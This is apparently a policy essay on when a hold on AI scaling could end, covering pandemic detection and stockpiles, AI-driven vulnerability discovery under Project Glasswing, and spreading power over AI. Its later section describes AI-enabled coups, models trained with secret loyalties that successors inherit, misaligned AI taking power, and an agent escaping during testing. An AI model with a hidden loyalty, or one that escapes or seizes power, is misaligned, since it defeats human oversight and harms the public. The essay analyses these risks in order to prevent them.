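Most wastewater testing checks only for a set list of diseases, so it would miss a new one. To find a new disease, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in the sample, nearly all of it harmless, and look for a sequence that becomes more common from week to week.

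Suppose that infections start with one person and double every 4 days. After $t$ days, the number of cases is

$$N = 2^{t/4}$$

If an outbreak starts with one case and doubles every four days, there will be 32 cases ($2^5$) after 20 days and about 1,000 ($2^{10}$) after 40. With 20 contacts per case, detecting the outbreak on day 20 would mean tracing about 640 people, which one city's health department could probably manage, but waiting until day 40 would raise that to about 20,000.

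To detect a virus one doubling time (4 days) earlier, when half as many people have it, a laboratory must read roughly twice as much genetic material. Moving detection from day 40 to day 20 would therefore take about 32 times as much reading, unless laboratories also improved their methods or took samples closer to the first cases, for example from aircraft.

Clinics can detect a disease that spreads among people whom wastewater testing doesn't reach. A doctor who has ruled out influenza and COVID-19 usually stops testing, but hospitals could send samples from unexplained severe cases for full sequencing. This can happen only once people are ill. If symptoms take five days to appear and the laboratory needs five more, the outbreak will have grown almost sixfold between the patient's infection and the result.

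*Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain classes of threat. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat detection as one of several defences. Another is identifying who carried out an attack, which could deter others.

Early warning helps only if someone acts on it. Otherwise, the outbreak noticed on day 20 will still reach 1,000 cases on day 40 and a million on day 80.

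### Masks and clean air

The quickest way to act is to stop people breathing in the virus. A small reduction in transmission can have a large effect, because it changes how fast the outbreak grows. If cases double every 4 days and each person infects others about five days after catching the virus, each person infects $2^{5/4}$, or about 2.4, others. If masks, cleaner air and fewer meetings prevent half of those infections, each person infects about 1.2 others and cases double only every 20 days. If they prevent 58%, the outbreak starts to shrink.

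An American N95 mask must filter out at least 95% of test particles, though it protects less when it fits badly. Reusable rubber respirators are better for a stockpile. A country with 50 million essential workers would need 5 billion disposable masks to give each worker one a day for 100 days, but only 50 million reusable respirators. At an assumed price of $30 each, the respirators would cost $1.5 billion, plus spare filters. These workers keep hospitals, water, power and food supplies running, so everyone else can stay at home.

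Clean indoor air would protect people who aren't wearing a mask. In a room with well-mixed air, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to how fast fans and filters clean it. Going from two air changes an hour to five, the minimum that American health officials have recommended since 2023, would cut the amount of virus by 60%. If half of all infections happened through shared air in such buildings, this would prevent roughly 30% of infections. The main gap is that few owners have to meet a standard for infection, because building codes mostly set ventilation for comfort and smells. Upgrades also take years, and they don't help much when people talk face to face.

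### Vaccines within 100 days

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, proposed having a vaccine ready for authorisation and mass production within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The G7 governments backed the goal. For comparison, Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. To go faster, developers would design prototype vaccines for each major virus family, arrange trials and have factories ready before a new threat appears.

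The next table shows why this goal depends on the earlier layers. It continues the same example and gives the number of cases 100 days after detection.

| After detection, cases double every | Detected on day 20 (32 cases) | Detected on day 40 (about 1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days (no response) | About 1 billion | More than the number of people alive |
| 10 days | About 33,000 | About 1 million |
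| 20 days | About 1,000 | About 33,000 |

A real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of people to infect, so the top row only shows that a vaccine would come too late. In the other rows, detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier reduces cases by a factor of 32. Slowing the doubling time from 10 days to 20 has the same effect, and slowing it from 4 days to 20 reduces cases by a factor of about a million. It would therefore be a poor choice for a government to spend everything on detection and have no masks to hand out.

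The 100 days also end before most people have had a dose. If production and delivery took another 100 days while cases doubled every 20, the outbreak would grow another 32-fold.

In August 2025 the US health department set back work towards this goal by cancelling 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines are among the quickest to redesign. Drug approval is also slow. Amodei writes that a typical candidate takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European process, and he thinks reforms could help biodefence. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency, but only if someone has a promising drug to submit.

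### Turning the defences into exit conditions

Screening could become an exit condition if the parties required it by law in every major supplier country. China, the United States and the European Union together have only 69% of gene-length suppliers, so even full compliance there would miss IFP's 80% target unless enough suppliers elsewhere also screened. A law wouldn't show that the screening works, so officials would also have to place disguised test orders with suppliers picked at random. As in the trial search for hidden chips, they would need 29 refusals out of 29 to show a 90% refusal rate. In the test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, only two of 38 suppliers refused. IFP doesn't want attackers to learn which suppliers screen, so the parties could publish how many do without naming them.

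Health officials could test detection with blind exercises, adding a harmless genetic marker to sewage in amounts that doubled every 4 days, without telling the laboratories where or when. The pass mark should be set in cases rather than days. A disease that doubled every 2 days would reach 1,000 cases by day 20, so a laboratory could meet a 20-day target and still be too late to trace everyone's contacts. The exercise would also have to count false alarms. If 300 sites tested daily and one test in 10,000 gave a false alarm, officials would have to investigate about 11 a year, which seems tolerable. At ten times that rate, officials might start to ignore the alarms.

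Stockpiles for essential workers are the easiest condition to check. Inspectors can count the respirators, test a sample and time how long it takes to deliver them to a hospital chosen that morning. The cost is small for a large economy, and the equipment would also help against natural pandemics. The stockpiles could probably be ready within a few years, so a government that wants to end the hold would have little excuse for failing to meet this condition.

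The 100-day vaccine goal is harder to test. In a drill, organisers could reveal the genome of an animal virus that vaccine developers hadn't prepared for, and time them as they design a vaccine, make a large batch and complete a first safety trial. But a country could pass the drill and still fail in an emergency, because nobody could find out whether the vaccine protected people from disease without an outbreak, and success with one family of viruses might not carry over to another.

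All four conditions depend on which disease the parties prepare for. Halving transmission nearly stops the virus in the example, but with a virus as contagious as measles, where each case can infect a dozen others, each case would still infect six. The parties would have to name the diseases their defences must contain and rely on screening and model safeguards for anything worse. They could also match the conditions to the size of the rise in the ceiling. Screening, detection and stockpiles would be reasonable requirements before any rise that gave beginners noticeably more help. The vaccine drill, which would take longer to pass and prove less, makes more sense as a requirement for a large rise.

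## When would cyber defences be good enough?

People who defend computers have one advantage over people who fight pandemics, because once a programmer has fixed a flaw in software, millions of users can copy the fix at almost no cost. But each user still has to install it, and attackers can use the flaw against anyone who hasn't.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do things the program's makers meant to prevent. When someone reports a flaw, the program's maintainers check the report and release a fix (a patch) for users to install. Attackers may be looking for the same flaw in the meantime, and they need only one that hasn't been fixed. If a hospital's network has 50 serious flaws and its staff have a 98% chance of fixing each one in time, the chance that they fix all 50 is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%.

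### The window of exposure

The window of exposure is the time from when attackers can find a flaw to when most users have installed the fix. Many flaws have remained in old programs for years because nobody had the skill or patience to find them. When attackers get an AI model that can find them, the window of exposure begins for all those flaws at once.

Organisations take much longer to patch software flaws than attackers take to start exploiting them. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that the median time to patch is 87 days for flaws that attackers are already using and 107 days for others. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security firm Rapid7 found that most exploitation begins within days of a flaw becoming public. The typical organisation is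 therefore exposed for about 80 days to attacks that have already started somewhere.

This can happen even when defenders find the flaw first. A security company's AI agent discovered a flaw from February in BeyondTrust's software. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to use AI on flaws that vendors have already patched than to look for new ones.

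### Project Glasswing as a trial of a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, instead of releasing it to everyone (Anthropic, 2026). The project began with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "differential access".

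According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), most of the partners found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). It is less clear how much the new model improved the finding of flaws. In May, 21 organisations published 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free computing credits, so the organisations may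 have searched much harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

This evidence supports holding back a model that is unusually good at exploitation. It gives less support to the idea that defenders needed that model to begin. If older models could have found many of the same flaws, defenders could have started earlier with more money and staff.

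### How many of the flaws got fixed

Outsiders can follow only part of the project. Anthropic scans open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of what it has reported. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, checked the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the 5,276 entries left after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn findings: 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed, another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, and 193 had not.

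That figure is probably too low, because it counts only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, points out that Anthropic separately counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) puts that number at 629. The answer also depends on what one divides by.

| Way of counting | Fixed | Out of | Share |
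|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: unique ledger entries, November | 217 | 5,276 | 4% |
| Anthropic: flaws reported to maintainers, November | 629 | 5,087 | 12% |
| Anthropic: everything its models flagged, November | 629 | 37,966 | 2% |
| Anthropic: serious flaws reported to maintainers, May | 75 | 530 | 14% |

These counts exclude what partners fix in their own products, and Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox exceed VulnCheck's count of 217. Many reports are also recent, as the ledger grew by more than 4,600 entries between September and November. A burst of new reports lowers the share fixed even if maintainers work as fast as before.

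The situation is worse than a 12% patch rate implies. As Anthropic acknowledges, a released patch protects users only once they install it. The backlog is also growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, leaving 1,499 open. By 2 November the share patched had doubled, but the number open had tripled to 4,458. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over that period, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more.

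Some of the reports in the backlog shouldn't be there, and they take up time that volunteers could have spent on real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Of 34 reports, curl's maintainers rejected 19, rated six as minor and had nine still to assess. Reports can also overstate severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, in an earlier count, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

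Companies that fix their own code are much quicker. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The head start therefore seems to have worked fairly well for large companies with security staff and badly for volunteers. Paying for more maintainers would probably help open-source software more than a better model for finding flaws would.

### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

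The number of recorded vulnerabilities has risen sharply across the industry. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities. Microsoft's monthly updates have repeatedly broken the company's record for flaws fixed, and the October update fixed more than 1,400.

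VulnCheck also finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Because the number of recorded flaws has roughly doubled, from 48,150 to 100,222, the number exploited has doubled too, from about 670 to about 1,400. Google's narrower count rose from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, deliberately does not calculate the share of recorded vulnerabilities that are exploited. The total has grown partly because more organisations can now issue official vulnerability numbers. The share can also stay constant for unrelated reasons, and attackers have had less time to exploit the 2026 flaws.

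The doubled total is partly good news, because the flaws were already in the software, and each one that a defender finds and users patch is one fewer for attackers to use. So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck credits 442 of the recorded flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two of these that attackers have exploited. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher concludes that AI currently helps people find flaws more than it helps them exploit them.

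Parties to a hold would learn more from how long serious flaws remain unfixed in important systems, and how much damage attackers do through them, than from the total number of flaws or the share exploited. Neither of those last two figures would make a good exit condition, because both count a flaw that attackers used against ten companies the same as one they used against ten thousand.

### How long a head start lasts

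A head start lasts only as long as the adaptation buffer, the delay before a leading model's dangerous abilities become widely available. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner popularised the idea in 2025. She argued that dangerous abilities will eventually spread whatever governments do, because the cost of reproducing a given ability keeps falling, so governments should use the delay to prepare.

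The buffer usually ends when an open-weight model catches up with the leading models. To measure the lag, researchers give the same tests to many models, note when a leading model first reached a certain score, and see how long an open-weight model takes to match it. According to Moody's, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the lag for cyber abilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten. This method misses any gap that remains when both models score close to the maximum. It also misses any months in which a developer had a model internally before anyone else could test it.

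With this lag, open-weight models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, counting from April. But if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the usual trend, they might not reach it until the first half of 2027. The buffer protects only against people who have to wait for an open-weight model, not against spies who steal a leading model's weights or agents that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident.

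For a flaw that only the newest models can find, the window of exposure is roughly

$$W = \max(0,\; T - B)$$

where $T$ is the time defenders take to find, check, fix and install, and $B$ is the adaptation buffer. Anthropic's serious findings take two weeks to patch on average, and installing takes a median of 87 days, for a total of about 100 days. A four-month buffer would leave about three weeks for finding and checking the flaw, and a seven-month buffer nearly four months. Even then, half the affected systems would still be open when the buffer ran out, because 87 days is only the median. And the two-week average covers only flaws that somebody has got round to patching.

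During a hold, open-weight models would reach the ceiling within months, and then attackers and defenders would have equally good AI. The parties could delay this by forbidding developers to publish the weights of models close to the ceiling. But a ban would take useful tools away from small companies and volunteers who can't pay for the leading models, so the ban would make most sense as a temporary rule while maintainers clear the backlog.

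### Would a hold hurt defenders?

Attackers benefit first from better AI, since they can use a new model the day they get it, while a hospital has to test each patch before installing it. In the longer run, defenders have a good chance of gaining the advantage, because they can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and a flaw is gone for good once everybody has fixed it. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software far safer eventually, but thinks the transition is dangerous. Epoch AI thinks that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

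If defenders win in the long run, a hold might keep the world in the dangerous transition. Defenders with access to the leading models are now four to seven months ahead of anyone relying on open weights. A long hold would remove that lead and deny defenders AI that could do the slow parts of the job, such as writing patches that work. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models from the first half of 2026 to patch six serious flaws. The models seldom produced a complete fix. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved.

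That is a real drawback, and newer models can probably do better. But a steady supply of stronger models also creates work for defenders. After one Claude model had searched Firefox for flaws, the next one found hundreds more. If new models reveal another set of flaws every few months, and users take three months to install the fixes for the previous set, defenders never catch up. During a hold, the set of flaws that the best models can find would grow only through mistakes in new code, and people could work through it.

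So a hold helps defenders if their main constraint is a shortage of people, but hurts them if it is the quality of their AI. In late 2026 the constraint is mostly people. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. A stronger model would mostly add to that backlog, unless it was so reliable that maintainers could accept its patches without checking them. If developers became able to build such a model, the parties could let them train it and restrict its use to defenders, as in Project Glasswing. The parties would have to guard it very well, since an AI that can fix a flaw can usually exploit it too.

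### Three possible exit conditions

The simplest condition is that fixes keep pace with discoveries. A government could meet a target for the share fixed by telling its researchers to search less, so the parties should also estimate how many flaws remain. They could have two teams search the same program separately. If the first finds $n_1$ serious flaws, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the total is roughly

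$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team found 60 flaws, the other found 50, and 40 were the same, the program would contain about 75 flaws, of which the teams had found 70. The estimate would be too low if both teams used similar models, because they would tend to find and miss the same flaws. It also covers only flaws that AI at the held level can find. The parties could require that few serious flaws remain in a list of critical programs, and that 90% of important users install each fix within a period shorter than the current adaptation buffer. At present that would mean less than four months, and a median of 87 days does not come close to guaranteeing that.

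A more ambitious condition is that developers rewrite critical software or formally verify it. Roughly two thirds of the flaws with CVE numbers on Anthropic's dashboard are errors in how a program uses memory. Some programming languages prevent nearly all such errors, so rewriting old programs in them would remove a large class of flaws, though not others, such as mistakes in checking who a user is. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. A computer can check the proof, so neither side would have to trust the other's engineers. But the specification may be wrong, and proofs have taken a great deal of work. The best-known example, an operating-system core called seL4, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and its first proof took about 20 person-years. The Linux core has tens of millions of lines. AI should greatly reduce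 the work, but for now this condition would be reasonable only for a short list of programs, such as those that encrypt data or guard the weights of AI models. If it covered all critical software, the hold could last for decades.

Live exercises come closest to measuring whether hospitals would keep treating patients and the lights would stay on during a cyberattack. Testers using the best available AI model would try to disrupt a hospital chosen at random, under rules that protect patients. The hospital would pass if essential care continued and staff restored the main systems within, say, two days. Even if the testers got in, it could pass by cutting off the affected machines, working on paper and restoring its records from backups. Grid operators could practise on an isolated section of the grid. In 2018 DARPA, an American defence research agency, had utility crews restart a small grid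 on Plum Island, New York, while a team attacked its computers. As with the test orders for DNA, the parties could require 29 passes out of 29.

Many hospitals run the same software, so a single flaw could bring down hundreds in a week, and there wouldn't be enough specialists to repair them all. Testing hospitals one at a time would miss this danger, so some exercises should involve a whole region at once.

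An exercise with the held model also tests defences only against today's threat, while the parties have to decide about a stronger one. They could let one developer train a model slightly above the ceiling, in a guarded data centre, and give it first to maintainers and then to the testers. If the hospitals and grids that passed before still passed, the parties would have good evidence that cyber defences could cope with that rise in the ceiling. If many failed, the new model would stay restricted while defenders used it to fix what the testers had found.

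## How widely would power over AI have to be spread?

Giving a powerful model only to chosen defenders keeps it from attackers, but it also gives a few people an ability nobody else has, which they might use to seize control of a state. Even if they never did, AI could weaken most people's influence by replacing their work, or send most of the world's income to a few companies and countries. These three problems have different remedies, and a hold on scaling helps with some more than others.

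### Seizing a state without soldiers

A coup normally needs many helpers, and any of them can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on other people. The full report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), argues that AI could remove this dependence once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, planning and hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

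In the simplest version, a president replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey the president, so nobody is left to refuse an unlawful order. A company executive could instead give a model a secret loyalty, training it to work normally for everyone until it has a chance to help that executive take power. If the company then uses the model to train its successors, the successors may inherit the loyalty, and the army may later buy them. A plotter could also take power without controlling the government's AI, by having much better AI than anyone who might resist.

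A coup by an AI company is hard to imagine in 2026 because armies still consist mostly of people and AI companies have no tanks. It becomes easier to imagine as machines do more of the fighting. The obstacles are also smaller for a head of state, who already commands the army.

Another objection is that the AI might not stay loyal to the plotters. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control them, so misaligned AI could take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, and it means that safeguards against coups also protect against losing control of AI.

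### Losing influence bit by bit

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If companies replaced most workers with cheaper AI, tax revenue would come mainly from AI companies, so governments would have more reason to please those companies and less reason to please voters. AI would also produce more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. Any company or country that held back from using AI would fall behind its competitors. People might still vote and shop, but with little effect on what happens.

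A hold on AI capability would not necessarily stop the process, because companies could still give AI more jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could happen without any single transformative advance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the remedy lies outside the models, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

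*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A hold would interrupt that progress, which should at least slow the process they describe. People could also use their own AI to work out what they were losing, and vote to keep it while their votes still counted.

Oil states are a partial test of the mechanism, since their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxes. Many are autocracies, but Norway's government still answers to voters, perhaps because its democracy was well established before the oil arrived. If so, it matters a lot that strong institutions are in place before AI revenue arrives.

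### A few owners taking most of the income

In most rich countries, workers receive more than half of national income. If AI can do their jobs for less, much of that money goes to whoever owns the models, chips and data centres. Competition would pass some of it on to customers through lower prices, but a company with no close rival could keep it. In countries without AI companies, a government that used to tax call-centre workers may also find it hard to tax the foreign company whose AI replaced them.

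AI companies are nowhere near that position yet. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, less than 0.1% of world output. For comparison, 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's rough figure of $40 trillion a year for automating the whole economy.

Like job losses, unequal incomes are mostly reversible, unless the people who own the AI can stop any government from taxing them. In that case, the other two worries would apply again.

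### Searching models for hidden loyalties

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set rules against misuse and audit their systems for secret loyalties. A company could require several people to approve any change to a model's training, and keep records that nobody can alter alone. Auditors would search the training data for suspicious examples and test the model in simulations where it could easily help one person seize power.

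Auditors can find planted faults if they have enough access. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to hide an objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that an audit would catch a secret loyalty, because a real plotter would hide it more carefully.

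Plan A would let outsiders take part in the search by requiring companies to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo compares this requirement to the ingredient label on food. Disclosure would also make it harder for a company to bias a chatbot slightly towards one political party, which he fears could swing an election without anyone noticing.

### Several developers and wide access

If several companies have equally good AI, a secret loyalty in one company's AI doesn't give that company control of everything. Other companies' models can also check that AI's work. Under Plan A, slower progress and published research would let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

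A count of companies can be misleading, though. If company $i$ has a share $s_i$ of the computing power, the effective number of companies is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If three companies have 30% each and ten have 1% each, there are 13 companies, but the effective number is only 3.7. Even that overstates how widely power is spread if one president can give orders to all of them. Having several American companies protects well against a coup by one of their executives, but much less against one by the American government. Protection against a government requires strong developers in other countries, or courts and a legislature that can restrain it.

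Wide access matters too, because companies may use much better AI than they sell. In late November, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Companies have a strong reason to use their best models themselves. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI.

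A hold would narrow this gap if the ceiling covered internal models, since the leading developers would have to stop while everyone else caught up. If the ceiling covered only models on sale, the gap would keep growing out of public view, and the hold would make it easier to seize power. The parties could also require developers to offer each new model to courts, legislatures, newspapers and outside researchers soon after starting to use it themselves, so that a parliament investigating a minister, for example, would have AI as good as the minister's.

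### Limits on military and police use

Davidson and colleagues also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's model had a secret loyalty, models from the others could refuse to cooperate with it and alert people.

A law could require military and police AI to refuse the orders that a soldier must refuse, such as firing on peaceful protesters. It could also limit how much automated force any one commander can direct, and require that a court receive a record of every order. Protection comes from requiring the consent of many people. Trump and Xi's agreement to keep a human involved in major military operations would not provide that protection, because that human could be the person plotting to seize power.

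Governments will worry that such rules could lose them a war. But most of the benefit comes from restricting the use of force at home, so the rules could be strict for police and for troops inside the country, and looser for defence against a foreign army.

### Dividends and shared ownership

In Plan A, voters respond to mass unemployment by giving everyone a citizen's dividend. *Introducing Plan A* puts it at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation. The dividend rises so quickly because the government pegs it to computing power.

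For 340 million Americans, the first payment would come to $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of current American output. An economy several times larger could afford that. The second would come to about $540 trillion, roughly 17 times current output. This figure is hard to interpret, because the dividend grows 64-fold in two years while Plan A limits economic growth to one doubling a year. It must depend heavily on how one measures falling prices.

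The size of the dividend may matter less than whether people can count on it. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could at least vote for someone else at the next election. People would be in a much weaker position if a dividend were their whole income and their government no longer needed their work or feared their votes.

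Shared ownership could be harder to take away, particularly if the shares came with votes. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November, which made the fund's shares worth about $75 billion, or $9 for each person alive. These shares carry no ordinary votes, so the fund spreads some of Anthropic's wealth without spreading any control over the company.

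### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has tried harder than most companies to divide control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors and have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

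| Who | What they control | Who can overrule or outvote them | How their power could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | For one of the four, a board committee can refuse the trust's decision and put it to an employee vote | No end date, but shareholders and the trust can change the arrangement |
| The founders | Election of the other three directors, and most shareholder votes | If most founders can't agree, their share follows the public vote | It lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
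| Other employees | A vote on a few matters, including a disputed director | They can't start a vote on that director themselves | They lose leverage if AI does their work |
| Public shareholders | Up to 49.9% of general votes | The founders | They gain influence if the founders' share lapses |

Anthropic's seven founders hold a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the founders would still keep their 50.1% of the votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they would also keep it if the company issued more shares.

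The trust's majority is less secure than it looks. The trust can choose three directors freely, and the founders choose three. The employee vote applies to a seventh, "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee that can call this vote includes Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president. The founders' allies and the employees could therefore block the trust's choice for the seat that gives it a majority. In October, one of the trust's four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (Loops, 2026) notes that the company's charter at that time let the chief executive break ties.

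Outsiders can't fully tell how someone might remove the trust. Before the listing, the charter allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. But the trust agreement wasn't public, and loops presumes that it also lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If the founders' share lapses first, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to take over the board quickly.

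It is unclear who at Anthropic could stop a dangerous model. The company's trust has no authority over daily management, and *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) finds that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a release. OpenAI's rules are clearer, because a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation can halt a release under an agreement with California's attorney general.

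Formal powers can fail when people try to use them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the dispute was about trust rather than safety, but the episode still showed how much power the employees had. As AI does more of a company's work, that power will shrink, and so will the value of Anthropic's employee vote.

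Suppliers can also have influence without votes. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing, and Anthropic can still ask it for another $10 billion in financing. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it can't easily ignore the companies that provide it. An exit condition that relied on company charters would miss this kind of power and leave every safeguard in the hands of people connected with the company. Someone outside the company also needs the right to inspect it and stop a model. Embedded evaluators and a competent regulator could do this.

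### Spreading AI also spreads the means of attack

The more people have a dangerous model, the more likely one of them is to misuse or lose it. Suppose that each holder independently has a 1% chance a year of letting it reach an attacker and a 20% chance of joining a coup, and that a single refusal is enough to stop the coup.

| Number of holders | Chance that an attacker gets the model in a year | Chance that every holder joins the coup |
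|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 39% | Practically zero |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a handful of holders could be much better than either one holder or everyone. Nearly all the protection against a coup comes from the first few holders, while the danger of misuse keeps growing with each one added. The holders have to be independent, because five companies that all obey the same president protect against a coup no better than one.

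Access through a monitored service is safer than open weights because the developer's safeguards stay in place. But a developer that can close an attacker's account can also close the account of a newspaper that criticises it. Releasing the weights removes both that power and the safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to publish the weights of models whose misuse defenders can already handle, guarantee wide access to stronger models through several independent services, and limit the most dangerous abilities in biology and hacking to vetted users.

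This compromise helps much less with the other two worries. Five well-guarded companies could prevent a coup while taking most of the world's income, and people who can use AI through a service may still lose their jobs to it.

### Enforcing a hold concentrates power

Any body strong enough to enforce a hold would know where the world's AI chips are and be able to shut them down. If it also ran the only advanced AI project, it would have the kind of advantage the hold was meant to deny everyone. Scher and colleagues' proposal for a single monitored project carries this risk, and the monitoring would help only as long as the monitors stayed independent of the project.

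Plan A tries to avoid the problem by having each country regulate its own companies, with the others verifying what it does, instead of creating a single global regulator. This is better, but the United States and China would still jointly control the supply of chips, and other countries would not have a full vote. A small country might reasonably see this as two governments dividing the world's most valuable technology between them.

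One way to limit the danger is to separate the power to stop AI from the power to use it. The inspectors could order a data centre to shut down, but they would have no frontier models of their own except those needed for testing, and they could not approve a new project for a friend. They could still abuse the power to stop AI, for example by closing a rival's data centres on a pretext, so a court or a panel from several countries would need to review their orders quickly.

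### Can a fair distribution be an exit condition?

There is a good case for leaving distribution out of the exit conditions. People have always disagreed about how to share wealth and power, and they aren't about to agree now. One person may think a generous dividend is enough, while another wants public ownership of every data centre. The hold would never end if it had to last until both were satisfied.

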